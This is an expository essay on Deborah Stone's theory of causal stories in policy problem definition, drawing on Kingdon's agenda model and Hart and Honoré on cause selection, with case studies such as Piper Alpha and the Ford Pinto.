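# Causal stories and the politics of problem definition

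## How a condition becomes a public problem

A causal story is an account that attributes a harm to a cause, told to win support for a view of who should act. The American political scientist Deborah Stone set out a theory of such stories in 1989. Her theory is part of the study of problem definition, the contest over what kind of problem a bad condition is and whether government should deal with it. Earlier work in two fields helps explain her theory. Political scientists had asked why governments attend to some harms and neglect others, and philosophers of law had asked how people settle on one cause when an event has many.

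### Conditions and problems

A condition is something people put up with. Political scientists say it becomes a problem when people come to think that somebody, usually government, should do something about it.

Before there was a measles vaccine, nearly every child caught the disease, and some died. It would have made little sense to blame a health minister for these deaths, because no minister could have prevented them. Once a vaccine existed, children could be protected, so when a child caught measles, people could ask who had failed to protect them.

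*Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, traces how journalists' explanations for measles changed while the virus stayed the same. In the first years of the vaccine, they still treated measles as an accident of nature, though one that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about ignorance and carelessness, describing parents who did not understand the value of vaccination and politicians who did not realise that cutting a budget or programme would spread disease. Later still, they blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation about vaccines, or who believed it.

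John Kingdon, another American political scientist, asked what makes officials see a condition as a problem. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is still a standard work on the subject. *Analysis of the policymaking process in Burkina Faso's health sector*, which applies his framework, gives two of his answers: the condition violates an important value, or it compares badly with conditions in other countries. In both cases someone has to make the judgement, for example by comparing a country's rate of death in childbirth with a neighbour's and calling the gap a disgrace.

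Sociologists distinguish between "objectivist" and "constructionist" approaches to social problems. An objectivist tries to show that a condition does demonstrable harm to society, while a constructionist studies claims-making, which includes how people draw attention to a condition, the coverage they get, and how the public and policymakers respond. *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, a paper on teaching students to take such claims apart, notes that the factual part of a claim need not be true to succeed, as long as the audience believes it. This is a point about method, and it doesn't require doubting that the condition is harmful. A sociologist can study how campaigners made measles a public issue while fully accepting that measles kills.

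*The influence of policy narratives on evidence-informed decision-making in health policy*, a 2026 study of Swedish healthcare, observes that a problem can emerge in response to a proposed solution. Someone who already has a remedy to offer has good reason to look for a condition it would cure.

### The agenda and the policy window

Government cannot attend to everything that people call a problem. *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health* adopts Kingdon's definition of the policy agenda as the list of subjects to which officials, and the people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention at a given time. A subject can therefore be on the agenda even if no legislature has a bill on it, and a bill may wait years without receiving that attention.

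Kingdon wanted to know how subjects get onto this list. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In their model, problems, solutions and people with energy to spare move through an organisation more or less separately, and decisions depend heavily on which of them happen to meet. Kingdon reduced this to three "streams" running through government.

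- **Problems.** Officials learn of a bad condition from an indicator, such as a rise in deaths or costs, from feedback on an existing programme, or from what Kingdon called a focusing event, such as a disaster.
- **Policies.** Researchers, civil servants and other specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Proposals survive if they look technically feasible, fit the country's values, and seem likely to get past budget limits and public opinion.
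- **Politics.** Governments change, the public mood swings, and interest groups mobilise, all for reasons that may have nothing to do with the problem or the proposal.

Occasionally the three streams come together, and for a short time a subject has a real chance of action. Kingdon called this a policy window. Without a "policy entrepreneur" to use it, the window may well close and the streams separate again. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* describes this person's job as picking the indicators that best represent the problem, making decision-makers and the public aware of it, and then spotting the window and joining the problem to a proposal while the politics allow. Writers who use the framework disagree about how many streams must come together. Some require all three, while Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, a conference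 draft, puts the minimum at two.

Numbers and disasters do not turn a condition into a public problem by themselves. Kingdon observed that people who press for policy change spend much of their effort constructing an indicator and persuading others that it matters. Disasters get attention faster, especially when many people die at once. One plane crash that kills 200 people draws more notice than 200 separate fatal car accidents. But according to *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa that also draws on Kingdon, a focusing event such as a disaster has only a passing effect unless firmer evidence of a problem backs it up.

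All this explains when governments pay attention better than it explains what they do. A plane crash may open a window for action, but officials could use it to tighten pilot training, inspect maintenance yards or order a new part. Their choice depends a good deal on what they think caused the crash.

### Picking one cause out of many

Every event has many necessary conditions. A house fire would not have happened without a spark, but it also would not have happened without the oxygen in the air, the dry timber in the walls, or the builder who put up the house. Lawyers in English-speaking countries begin with a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of whether an action was in fact a cause. The test is good at ruling out things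 that made no difference, but it cannot distinguish the spark from the oxygen, since both pass.

Almost everyone would say a spark caused a fire, though the fire also needed oxygen and fuel. Picking one of an event's many conditions as "the" cause is called cause selection. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1843, thought the habit capricious and held that the real cause, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions. The Oxford legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed, arguing in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that ordinary people, lawyers and historians all select causes on principles that can be stated.

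Hart and Honoré found two such principles, which the philosopher Dray (1986) explains with their examples in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*. People pick abnormal conditions as causes over normal ones. If a hurricane strikes a place that has never had one, people say the hurricane caused the damage. If it strikes a place that has hurricanes every year, they blame the residents who never strengthened their houses. People also favour voluntary human acts as causes. If a man knows a hurricane is coming and secretly loosens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, he caused the collapse, even though the wind brought the roof down.

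The same two principles determine where people stop tracing causes. Any cause has causes of its own, so an inquiry could in theory go back forever. Hart and Honoré noticed that people will trace a chain of events back to an abnormal condition or a deliberate act but are reluctant to go further. Courts do much the same. If a second person steps in after the defendant and causes the harm freely and on purpose, courts will often hold that the second person has broken the chain, and the defendant escapes liability. A second person who was merely negligent does not usually break the chain, though a freak coincidence can.

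Hart and Honoré thought that a lawyer or historian could apply these principles without becoming a moralist. Dray is not convinced, and the best evidence against them is one of their own examples. A famine follows a drought in a poor country. A local peasant says that the drought caused it, because in an ordinary year the rain is enough. Officials of a world food authority say that the government caused it by failing to store grain. The officials do not deny that the drought was necessary, but they differ from the peasant over what counts as normal, and weather records could not settle that disagreement. The peasant compares this year with other years and expects nothing from the government. The officials know that droughts recur, so they treat the drought as normal and compare what this government did with what a government in its position ought to do.

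Judgements about voluntary action raise the same difficulty. Dray's example is the historian Norman Graebner's account of the 1846 war between the United States and Mexico. Graebner placed the cause entirely on the American side, although he granted that Mexico had been obstinate and had moved its troops provocatively. He argued that the United States could have pressed harder, eased its demands or let matters drift, while Mexico could only fight or give in, and national honour ruled out giving in. A reader who gives national honour less weight will conclude that Mexico also had a choice and was partly the cause of the war.

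A fixed set of principles may also fail to cover all the purposes for which people look for causes. In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Investigators concentrated on a worker who, during routine cleaning, had failed to insert a device that would have kept water out of a tank. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson instead emphasizes factors such as the alarms and refrigeration that the plant had switched off to save money. Both the worker's omission and these shutdowns contributed to the disaster. An investigator who wants to reconstruct that night's events has reason to stop at the worker, while an engineer who wants to prevent another release has reason to look further. Mill's complaint holds to the extent that the choice of cause depends on the purpose of the inquiry, but the choice is hardly capricious, since each side can give reasons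 for it.

### Stone's thesis

Hart and Honoré wrote mainly about people who are trying to identify the cause correctly. Stone writes about politics, where the people who choose the cause often have something to gain from the choice.

Stone trained in political science and took her first job at Duke University, in an institute that hoped to make government more scientific. In *Get those voices at the table!*, an interview with van Ostaijen and Jhagroe (2015), she recalled colleagues who thought of policy mechanically, as inputs and outputs, and students who learned in their other courses that the right technique would find the right answer. She disagreed, but at first had trouble teaching the alternative. This led some years later to her textbook *Policy Paradox and Political Reason* (1988), which treats policymaking as a struggle over values and ideas. Her article *Causal Stories and the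 Formation of Policy Agendas* appeared a year after the book, in the summer 1989 issue of Political Science Quarterly.

Most readers have since learned the theory from the book. Stone revised it in 1997, 2002 and 2012, and the later editions are titled *Policy Paradox: The Art of Political Decision Making*. (The publisher calls the 2012 version the third edition, though it is the fourth.) Textbooks often cite the book instead of the article. For instance, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* takes Stone's four kinds of cause (accidental, inadvertent, intentional and mechanical) from the 2002 edition.

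"Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989) argues that no condition has an inherent property that makes it a problem. People in politics make it one by telling a story that describes a harm, attributes it to someone's conduct, and calls on government to stop it. The decisive step is to present the harm as the result of human action rather than fate, for which nobody is answerable. Those who would have to pay or change their ways have every reason to attribute it to fate again. The outcome matters to both sides because the accepted cause affects who bears responsibility and which remedies look sensible.

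Stone builds on Hart and Honoré's account of the famine, in which the peasant and the food officials have different standards of what is normal. On Stone's account, people can fight over the standard itself. An opposition party that wants to bring down the government will try to persuade the peasant that droughts are to be expected but an empty granary is not. If it succeeds, the peasant will see the empty granary as the cause of the famine, even though the facts about the drought haven't changed.

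The thesis also fills a gap in Kingdon's account, since a story about the cause connects a problem to one proposal and not another. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* gives the example of New York City's attempt in 2013 to limit sugary drinks to sixteen ounces. Obesity has many causes, including poor diet in general, lack of exercise and genetics, so a limit on drink size makes sense only to someone who has already singled out sugar in drinks. But *One Health in the public mind*, a 2026 study of how the public explains diseases that pass from animals to people, still calls the link between problem definitions and causal stories "undertheorized".

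Stone has sometimes put the case more strongly than the thesis needs. In the 2002 edition, as quoted by Warnement, Stone writes that in politics "causal theories are neither right nor wrong", and that conflicts over them are "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". The second claim restates the theory, but the first is much harder to defend. If someone blames a measles outbreak on the vaccine, and the outbreak would have happened just the same without it, that person is wrong, however many people accept the story. People can still fight over the choice among conditions that did contribute, such as the drought and the missing grain, because the facts don't settle it, and the 1989 thesis requires only that.

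Critics have also complained of relativism, though mostly about values. Andy Williams, a policy analyst, objected in 2002 that Stone's approach takes political assumptions apart and offers no moral standard in their place. When van Ostaijen and Jhagroe raised this objection, Stone conceded much of it. Stone does not believe in a universal standard that everyone could accept, and regards even efficiency as a social construction. But Stone is willing to tell other people that they are wrong, and said, for example, that if a perfectly inclusive public debate ended in a decision to let people starve, the decision would still be impermissible. This is a reasonable answer about values, but it doesn't address whether a causal story can be false.

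## Stone's four kinds of cause

Stone begins with two everyday ways of explaining an event, which she takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A natural explanation involves no intention, as when a warm front meets a cold front and causes a storm, while a social explanation attributes the event to what somebody wanted. Adams (2012) quotes Stone's names for the two, the "realm of fate and accident" and the "realm of control and intent", in *Individual Interpretation Matters*, which rebuilds the typology from Stone's article and the 2002 edition of the book.

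Deliberate actions often have unintended consequences, as when a doctor prescribes a drug and it gives the patient a rash. Stone therefore asks of any harm whether someone guided the action that led to it and whether someone intended the consequences. Each question has two answers, which gives four kinds of cause.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines that perform as designed but cause harm, brainwashed people | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
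| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: oppression, conspiracies that work | Inadvertent cause: carelessness, unforeseen side effects |

The examples are Stone's. Only accidental causes lie wholly outside human control. With the other three kinds, somebody had at least some control over what happened and can get at least some of the blame.

### Accident, intent and inadvertence

People who call a harm accidental claim that nobody intended either the event or its result. On this view, nobody could have prevented the harm, nobody is to blame for it, and people can only reduce the damage. Storms and earthquakes are the standard examples. Adams, following other scholars, adds disease and war, although war fits the category poorly because people start wars.

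Even weather does not always count as an accidental cause. In 1923 the Kansas Supreme Court refused to treat a blizzard as an act of God because storms as severe had struck before. Hwang (2024) observes in *The complex interplay of causal narratives in public policy and political discourse* that arguments about hurricanes now often turn into arguments about climate change, and so about how people have made hurricanes worse.

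Intentional causes are at the other extreme. Somebody acted on purpose and either wanted the harm or, in Stone's definition as Adams reports it, acted with full knowledge of what the consequences would be. That person had control and takes full blame. Maricopa Community Colleges give the example of cigarette manufacturers who went on selling tobacco after they had evidence that it was harmful. Stone also includes conspiracies, in which a few people benefit from a plan that hurts many others. (The cell covers actions with good results too. Stone calls these rational action, and they rarely give anyone a grievance.)

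Inadvertent causes cover a much wider range of conduct, in which someone acted on purpose but did not mean to cause the harm. Sometimes a well-meant act has a harmful effect that nobody expected. In Hwang's example, governments promoted biofuels to cut emissions and caused more deforestation. Sometimes the person did not know what experts could have told them, as in Stone's example of people who eat junk food without understanding that it may give them heart disease. And sometimes the person was careless or reckless. The blame varies accordingly. Few people would condemn a minister for a side effect that no expert predicted, but a driver who runs a red light and kills someone may go to prison.

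Stone's discussion of safety at work shows how easily a story can shift from inadvertent to intentional cause. Managers say that workers know the machines are dangerous but leave off their protective gear to work faster. Workers say that managers know the hazards but don't check the equipment properly. Both are stories of carelessness, told about different people. In a more radical version, managers knowingly skimp on safety for profit, and the cause becomes intentional.

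According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, Stone regarded inadvertent causes as a common liberal explanation of problems and intentional causes as a conservative one. The study's own evidence on measles doesn't fit this well. Both kinds of story appeared in both newspapers it compares, although the papers had different politics. And as coverage moved towards intentional causes, vaccination policy moved in what the study considers a liberal direction, with more federal provision and oversight and wider local powers to require vaccination.

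### The mechanical cell

Mechanical causes are the easiest of the four to misunderstand, because they need not involve machines. Stone's definition, which Maricopa Community Colleges quote, covers anything without a will of its own that has been "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to bring about a particular result. Stone includes brainwashed people, and also officials who apply a rule by rote, because she sees them as carrying out the will of whoever wrote it.

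Australia's "robodebt" scheme is an example. From 2016, a government computer system spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Many of these people owed nothing, because they had earned their money in months when they were not claiming. The computer was working properly, doing the calculation officials had set it to do.

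In a mechanical story, blame falls on the person behind the machine or the clerk, but some of it tends not to reach them. A minister can say that she never looked at an individual case, and a clerk can say that he only followed the rules. People who agree on every step of what happened can still disagree about how much blame each deserves, which depends on how closely the minister directed the clerk and how much choice the clerk had.

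A machine that breaks down belongs under accident, where Stone's table lists "machines that run amok" next to weather and earthquakes. Adams's version of the table omits this entry, which makes it easier to assume that any harm done by a machine belongs under mechanical cause. Stone's distinction depends on whether the machine was carrying out somebody's purpose. A guard dog that attacks a burglar has done what its trainer wanted, but if the same dog attacks the trainer's children, it has run amok.

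Stone puts a runaway machine in the same cell as an earthquake because the typology classifies the stories people tell, and "it just went wrong" is a story in which nobody had control. A manufacturer will often be glad to tell that story. An injured customer can answer that the manufacturer never tested the machine properly, which makes the cause inadvertent. Evan and Manion (2002), in *Minding the Machines*, describe the conventional view that nobody can predict or prevent natural disasters but that people can do both with disasters of their own making. On that view, the machine differs from the earthquake because somebody built it and could have built it better. Evan and Manion think this view needs another look.

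### One leak, four causes

Suppose gas escapes through a valve on a tank at a chemical factory one winter night, and thirty people in the next street are hospitalized. Everyone agrees that this happened, but they disagree about what anyone did or intended.

The company says that the hardest frost on record cracked the valve. Nobody opened it or wanted the gas to escape, so the cause is accidental and the people in hospital were unlucky.

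A union representative says the plant manager put off the valve's yearly inspection to keep production going. The manager did this on purpose but expected the valve to hold, so the cause is inadvertent. The manager is to blame for taking the risk.

Suppose a tank releases gas into a street, and an engineer says nothing was wrong with the valve. The pressure had passed a set limit, so the control system opened the valve before the tank could burst, as the company's designers had planned. Nobody on the night shift decided to release the gas. This is a mechanical cause, and the blame goes back to the people who chose to point the vent at the street.

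A former employee says the manager opened the valve by hand because proper disposal of the gas was expensive, and knew the gas would reach the houses. In this account, the cause is intentional and the manager takes all the blame.

Evidence could rule out some of these stories. An intact valve would disprove the company's story about the frost, and a log from the control system would show whether the pressure had risen. But a cracked valve looks the same whether the manager forgot the inspection or skipped it knowing the danger. The choice between cells often depends on what somebody knew, which is usually harder to prove than what they did.

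When people pick out one condition as the cause, they may also have partly decided which of Stone's four kinds applies, before anyone mentions intent. *About Norms and Causes* retells an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which someone lights a cigarette and there is an explosion. In a house, it makes sense to say that leaking gas caused the explosion, but in an oil refinery it makes more sense to say that smoking did. A gas leak could well be an accident, whereas lighting a cigarette in a refinery is careless at best.

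### Complex causes

Some explanations have no place in the table because they name nobody in particular. Stone calls these complex causes and describes three kinds.

A systemic explanation holds that modern technologies and organisations have so many interacting parts that some failures are inevitable. The best-known version is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on nuclear power stations and other high-risk systems. An institutional explanation attributes a problem to the fixed habits of large, long-established organisations. Stone's example is that armed services keep buying ever more elaborate and expensive weapons whoever is in charge. A historical explanation traces a problem to old choices that have become hard to undo, often because the people who could undo them benefit from the status quo. Hwang's example is that choices made during the Second World War still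 shape health insurance in the United States.

The factory leak could have any of these kinds of complex cause. Perhaps the frost, a sticking valve and a confusing alarm were each harmless alone, and nobody could have foreseen the combination. Perhaps the safety inspectors had worked with the company for so long that they no longer inspected anything carefully. Or perhaps the city built the houses beside the factory a century ago, when workers had to walk to their jobs, and nobody has since had the money to move the houses.

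Stone thinks explanations like these are of little use in politics because they offer no single place where somebody has control, no plausible candidate to take responsibility, and no obvious point at which to intervene. If a problem results from a century of town planning, for example, there is no one person whose resignation campaigners could demand.

English health policy gives some support to this view. *Causal narratives in public health* finds that simple causal stories dominate political discussion of how to prevent non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease. In the usual story, a person's behaviour creates a risk that leads to disease, and changing the behaviour prevents it. The paper traces this pattern to infectious disease, where someone who knows how a germ causes illness can try to block it. It argues that how a disease arises and how to prevent it are separate questions.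 For instance, everyone may agree that smoking causes cancer and still not know how to get people to stop. The paper is good evidence that politicians prefer simple causes, but weaker evidence that a complex explanation would fail if they tried one.

An institutional explanation did lead to reform after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988 a leak caused an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift, not knowing this, started the pump. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, looked beyond the two crews and criticised the platform's system for tracking maintenance, how its operator, Occidental, managed safety, and how the government regulated the industry. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both promoting oil production and protecting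 workers' safety. Occidental was never prosecuted, but the government accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations. It moved offshore safety to a separate body, the Health and Safety Executive, and new regulations in 1992 required every operator to submit a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified the major hazards on its platform and had them under control.

Cullen's explanation was largely institutional, but it supplied the point of intervention that Stone says such explanations lack. One department had two conflicting jobs, and the government could give one of them to somebody else. It also helped that so many deaths at once had opened what Kingdon would call a policy window, and that the inquiry could criticise a named company as well as a system. A single success can't overturn a claim about what usually happens in politics, but it suggests that an institutional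 explanation can succeed if it identifies a particular arrangement that somebody has the power to change.

Someone can still be to blame when the explanation is complex. *Causation and Responsibility in a Complex World* (2013) points out that people can exercise power at a distance by arranging the situation in which others must choose. It describes students playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game based on a story in which a district attorney gives each of two suspects a reason to betray the other. Some of the students ask who set things up this way, and insist on being the district attorney next time. People who blame "the system" can also ask who set it up. If somebody turns out to have designed it to produce this result, the cause changes from complex to mechanical.

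### Overlapping cells

Most disasters have several causes, which may belong in different cells. *addressing catastrophic risks* notes that both people and nature can cause a catastrophe or make one worse. The frost may have been the hardest on record, and the manager may also have skipped the inspection. This is only a small problem for the table as long as one uses it to classify claims about a harm rather than the harm itself.

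The mechanical cell has a worse problem, because its two halves describe different parties. With an inadvertent cause, the same person acts purposefully and does not intend the result. With a mechanical cause, one party has the intention and another performs the unguided action. The designers of the factory's control system set the pressure limit purposefully and intended the gas to escape. The cause is therefore intentional with respect to the designers and mechanical with respect to the valve. Both classifications are correct, but the table cannot show that they apply to different things.

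### Harm that is foreseen but not wanted

It is also unclear whether a harm counts as intended when somebody foresaw it without wanting it. Cigarette manufacturers presumably did not want their customers to die, but they wanted the sales and had evidence that deaths would follow. The cause seems inadvertent if intention depends on what they wanted, since the deaths were a side effect, but intentional if it depends on what they knew. Stone's definition mentions full knowledge, which supports the second reading, and the table lists only *unforeseen* side effects under inadvertence. But people seldom have full knowledge. The plant manager who skips an inspection might think there is a one in fifty chance of a leak, and Stone's wording doesn't make clear how high the chance would have to be before the leak counted as intended.

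Research on blame does not settle how much foresight should count as intent. The psychologist Alicke (2000) lists intention and foresight as separate criteria of blame. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), which aims to make language models judge causes as people do, combines them. Under its instructions, an action is intended if the agent is aware of its potential consequences and knowingly does something that leads to a foreseeable bad outcome. This definition is too broad for Stone's purposes. Every driver knows that driving can kill people, so almost any careless driver who killed someone would count as having done so intentionally, and most careless acts would no longer belong in Stone's inadvertent cell.

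Ordinary usage doesn't settle what counts as intended either. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme for the money. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said that the chairman had helped it intentionally, although the chairman's attitude was the same. In her table, Stone assumes that people work out what someone intended before they decide how much to blame them. Knobe's result suggests that people sometimes decide on blame first, and that this affects what they think was intended.

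### Malfunctions in the wrong cell

Later writers often classify plain malfunctions as mechanical causes. Maricopa Community Colleges, for example, classify Hawaii's false missile warning of 2018 this way. Human error set off the warning, and officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. But nobody had designed the system to keep people in a panic. The person who sent the warning made a mistake, and the designers probably made another, so both causes are inadvertent.

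Hwang goes further and defines mechanical causes as system failures and other problems that arise from complicated technology. One of Hwang's examples is the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Hackers stole the personal data of well over a hundred million people after the company failed to install a security update. The theft was intentional and the failure to update was inadvertent, so neither fits Stone's mechanical category.

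Adams correctly defines a mechanical cause as a purposeful actor working through other people, machines or routines, but gives the example of an official who mishandles a tax return through absent-mindedness. The example doesn't fit, because that official is just careless. An official who follows a bad rule to the letter may be a mechanical cause.

Mechanical cause can be mistaken for malfunction, partly because people speak of a "mechanical failure" when an engine breaks down. Stone's definition doesn't prevent the mistake. A machine designed to produce certain consequences is still a designed machine on the day it fails, so a reader could easily take the definition to cover anything a machine does. The mistake matters because it reverses the accusation. Calling robodebt mechanical in Stone's sense means that officials got the calculation they had asked for, while calling it a malfunction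 suggests that the computer failed to do what they wanted.

### How far the table can be repaired

Fixing the mechanical cell takes only a test of whether the machine, routine or person did what somebody set it up to do. If it did, the cause is mechanical. If it didn't, the cause is inadvertent when somebody should have prevented the failure and accidental when nobody could have. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* is more useful here than it was on intention, because it treats a machine's malfunction as a norm violation and records it separately from anybody's intentions.

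The overlap between cells calls for a larger change, asking about each party separately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of the risks that people attribute to artificial intelligence, does something similar. It records whether a source attributes a risk to a human or an AI system and, separately, whether the source presents the risk as intentional. Threats to privacy, for example, appear under both humans and AI systems, and as both intentional and unintentional. An investigator could use the same method to record the factory's designers as purposeful and its valve as unguided.

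Intention needs more than two values, and American criminal law already has a suitable scale. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, has four levels, from most to least culpable. People act purposely if they want the result, knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, recklessly if they consciously run a serious and unjustified risk, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it. The manager who skipped the inspection was reckless if the danger had crossed his mind and negligent if it hadn't, but both cases count as inadvertent in Stone's table.

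*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) offers a similar fix for the accidental category. It calls a failure accidental only if nobody foresaw it or could reasonably have foreseen it, and it rates how preventable the failure was on a separate scale. Under this definition, a runaway machine would not count as an accident merely because nobody was steering it.

These changes expand Stone's two-by-two table to fifteen boxes, because the designers, the manager and the night shift could each be placed at one of the Model Penal Code's four levels or under blameless accident. Nobody argues about a gas leak that way in a newspaper or a parliament. Stone's four cells are good enough for sorting public claims, which are usually as crude as "it was nobody's fault" or "they knew", but finding out whether such a claim is true requires the finer scale. Complex causes fit neither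 scheme, because there is no identified party whose intentions one could rate.

The repairs also depend on judgements that no table can supply, such as whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a record frost, or whether it should have inspected its valves every year or only every second year. People will answer according to what they expect of companies, just as the peasant and the food officials disagreed about the famine because they expected different things of a government.

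## How political actors move a problem from one kind of cause to another

A harm can move from one cell of Stone's table to another while the facts about it stay the same. Stone thinks that political arguments about causes are largely attempts to move harms between cells. Usually someone is trying to move a harm from the accidental cell to one of the other three.

Stone's 1989 article gives examples of books that moved a problem from one kind of cause to another and started a national argument. Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) examined a year of deaths in the industries around Pittsburgh. Employers tended to blame careless workers, but Eastman traced many of the deaths to machines and working conditions that employers had not made safe. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) told readers that pesticides were killing birds and fish. This moved the harm from accident to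 inadvertence, because people sprayed the pesticides deliberately but did not intend to kill wildlife. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) turned attention from reckless drivers to manufacturers who had skimped on safety. Eastman and Nader both took harms that people already blamed on individual carelessness and attributed them to decisions made by companies.

### Accusers and accused

The kind of cause an accuser can establish depends on her evidence. To move a harm out of the accidental cell, she only has to show that someone's action contributed to it. A charge of carelessness also requires evidence such as a warning that the person ignored. A charge of intent requires evidence of what the person knew or wanted, often an internal memo or a witness to the decision. The neighbours of a leaking chemical factory might first show that the gas came through the company's valve, then discover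 the missed inspection, and only years later find the email in which the manager said to skip it.

Stone ranks the defences open to those accused of causing a problem. The strongest is to blame nature. The next strongest is to blame someone else, preferably for acting on purpose. This is weaker because the other party, unlike nature, will dispute the charge. Adams quotes Stone's remark that inadvertence is the weakest defence, "especially of the unforeseen consequences variety".

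American cigarette companies relied on two defences for decades. In the 1950s and 1960s they paid for and publicised research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as heredity and air pollution. After federal law put a warning on every packet in 1966, they could also tell juries that smokers knew the danger and chose it. The two defences were hard to reconcile, since the companies were claiming both that nobody had proved the danger and that everybody knew about it. Even so, no smoker collected damages for more than forty years after the first lawsuit in 1954.

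Political actors can shift blame to the victim, as the cigarette companies found. Employers in Eastman's time likewise blamed dead workers for their own deaths. This is easier than blaming a rival company, because the dead cannot answer and their families seldom have a company's means of replying publicly.

The accused can also argue that the problem has complex causes. Stone may be right that complex explanations are of little use to reformers, but they are very useful to anyone who expects to be blamed. A company accused of causing harm on purpose may gladly fund a long study of the many factors involved, and the study may well be accurate.

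### Strong and weak positions

In the 2002 edition of *Policy Paradox*, Stone calls accident and intent relatively strong positions, and mechanical and inadvertent cause relatively weak ones. A claim of accident clears everyone of blame, and a claim of intent puts all of it on one party. According to Stone, each side tries to hold one of the strong positions and falls back on a weaker one if it must.

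The two weaker positions concede part of the other side's case. A company that says it never foresaw the leak has admitted that it caused the leak, and people will ask why it didn't foresee it. A minister who says a computer sent out the wrongful debt notices has admitted that somebody told the computer what to do. An accuser who settles for a weaker charge also concedes something. If she says the manager was careless, he can reply that everybody makes mistakes, whereas he would have to deny outright a charge that he opened the valve on purpose.

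This ranking compares how much each story achieves if people believe it, not how hard it is to make them believe it. Intent is the most damaging charge and usually the hardest to prove. People injured by a company in the United States generally sue for negligence, partly for that reason and partly because liability insurance normally covers carelessness but excludes harm the policyholder meant to cause. A plaintiff who proves intent may find that no insurer will pay her, so in these cases the inadvertent story is the stronger one for the accuser.

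Inadvertence can also be a good defence once blaming nature is no longer plausible. If investigators already have the maintenance records, for example, a plant manager can no longer blame the frost, and saying he forgot will protect him much better than saying he knew. Stone's ranking works best early in a dispute, when both sides can still use any of the causal stories.

### The argument from calculated risk

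Some harms can be predicted in total but not case by case. A car manufacturer with good records, for example, can say roughly how many of its cars will catch fire, but not which ones. Stone describes how reformers use this fact to move a harm towards intent. They show that an activity causes harm at a predictable rate, and that the people in charge knew the rate and went ahead. The harm then looks less like bad luck and more like something those people decided to accept, usually on somebody else's behalf. Stone calls this calculated risk.

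The argument depends on scale. Suppose each car of a certain model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in a fire. A single owner can reasonably ignore the danger, but a company that sells ten million of these cars should expect about ten deaths, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. The company is practically certain that people will die, although it doesn't know who. Practical certainty is the Model Penal Code's test for causing a result knowingly.

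The best-known American example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published a Ford memo comparing the cost and benefit of preventing fuel fires. Prevention would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in total. It would avoid 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, a benefit Ford valued at $49.5 million by counting each death as $200,000. The next year a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager badly burned in a Pinto fire, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

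The famous memo was weaker evidence against Ford than the company's critics supposed. Ford had written it for federal regulators, who were considering a rule about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks industry-wide and didn't deal with rear-end collisions. The $200,000 figure also came from the regulators. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz set out much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The jury heard better evidence at the trial, including that Ford had considered cheap ways to protect the Pinto's tank and had gone ahead without them.

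Evidence that a company calculated a risk is good evidence that it knew people would be harmed, but poor evidence that it intended the harm. A government that sets a motorway speed limit knows roughly how many people will die at that speed and how many fewer would die at a lower one, yet few people would say that it intends the deaths. The difference between the motorway and the Pinto, if there is one, is whether the risk was worth taking, given what people would have had to give up to reduce it. If it wasn't, the company was reckless. That is a serious charge, but Stone's table has no separate cell for recklessness, so the accusation tends to become one of intent.

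The argument also creates a problem for people who try to act responsibly. Nobody can tell whether a risk was worth taking without comparing its costs and benefits, but critics held a written comparison of this kind against Ford. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors tended to punish a car company more heavily if it had analysed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement. A company might conclude from such results that it is safer not to do the analysis, and it could then truthfully say that any harm was inadvertent.

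### What helps a causal story to hold

Winning the argument once is seldom enough, because opponents go on telling their own version. According to Stone, a causal story is more likely to become the one that guides policy if the people telling it are prominent and can get into the media, if it fits the national mood and widespread, deeply held values, and if the remedy it implies doesn't radically redistribute wealth or power.

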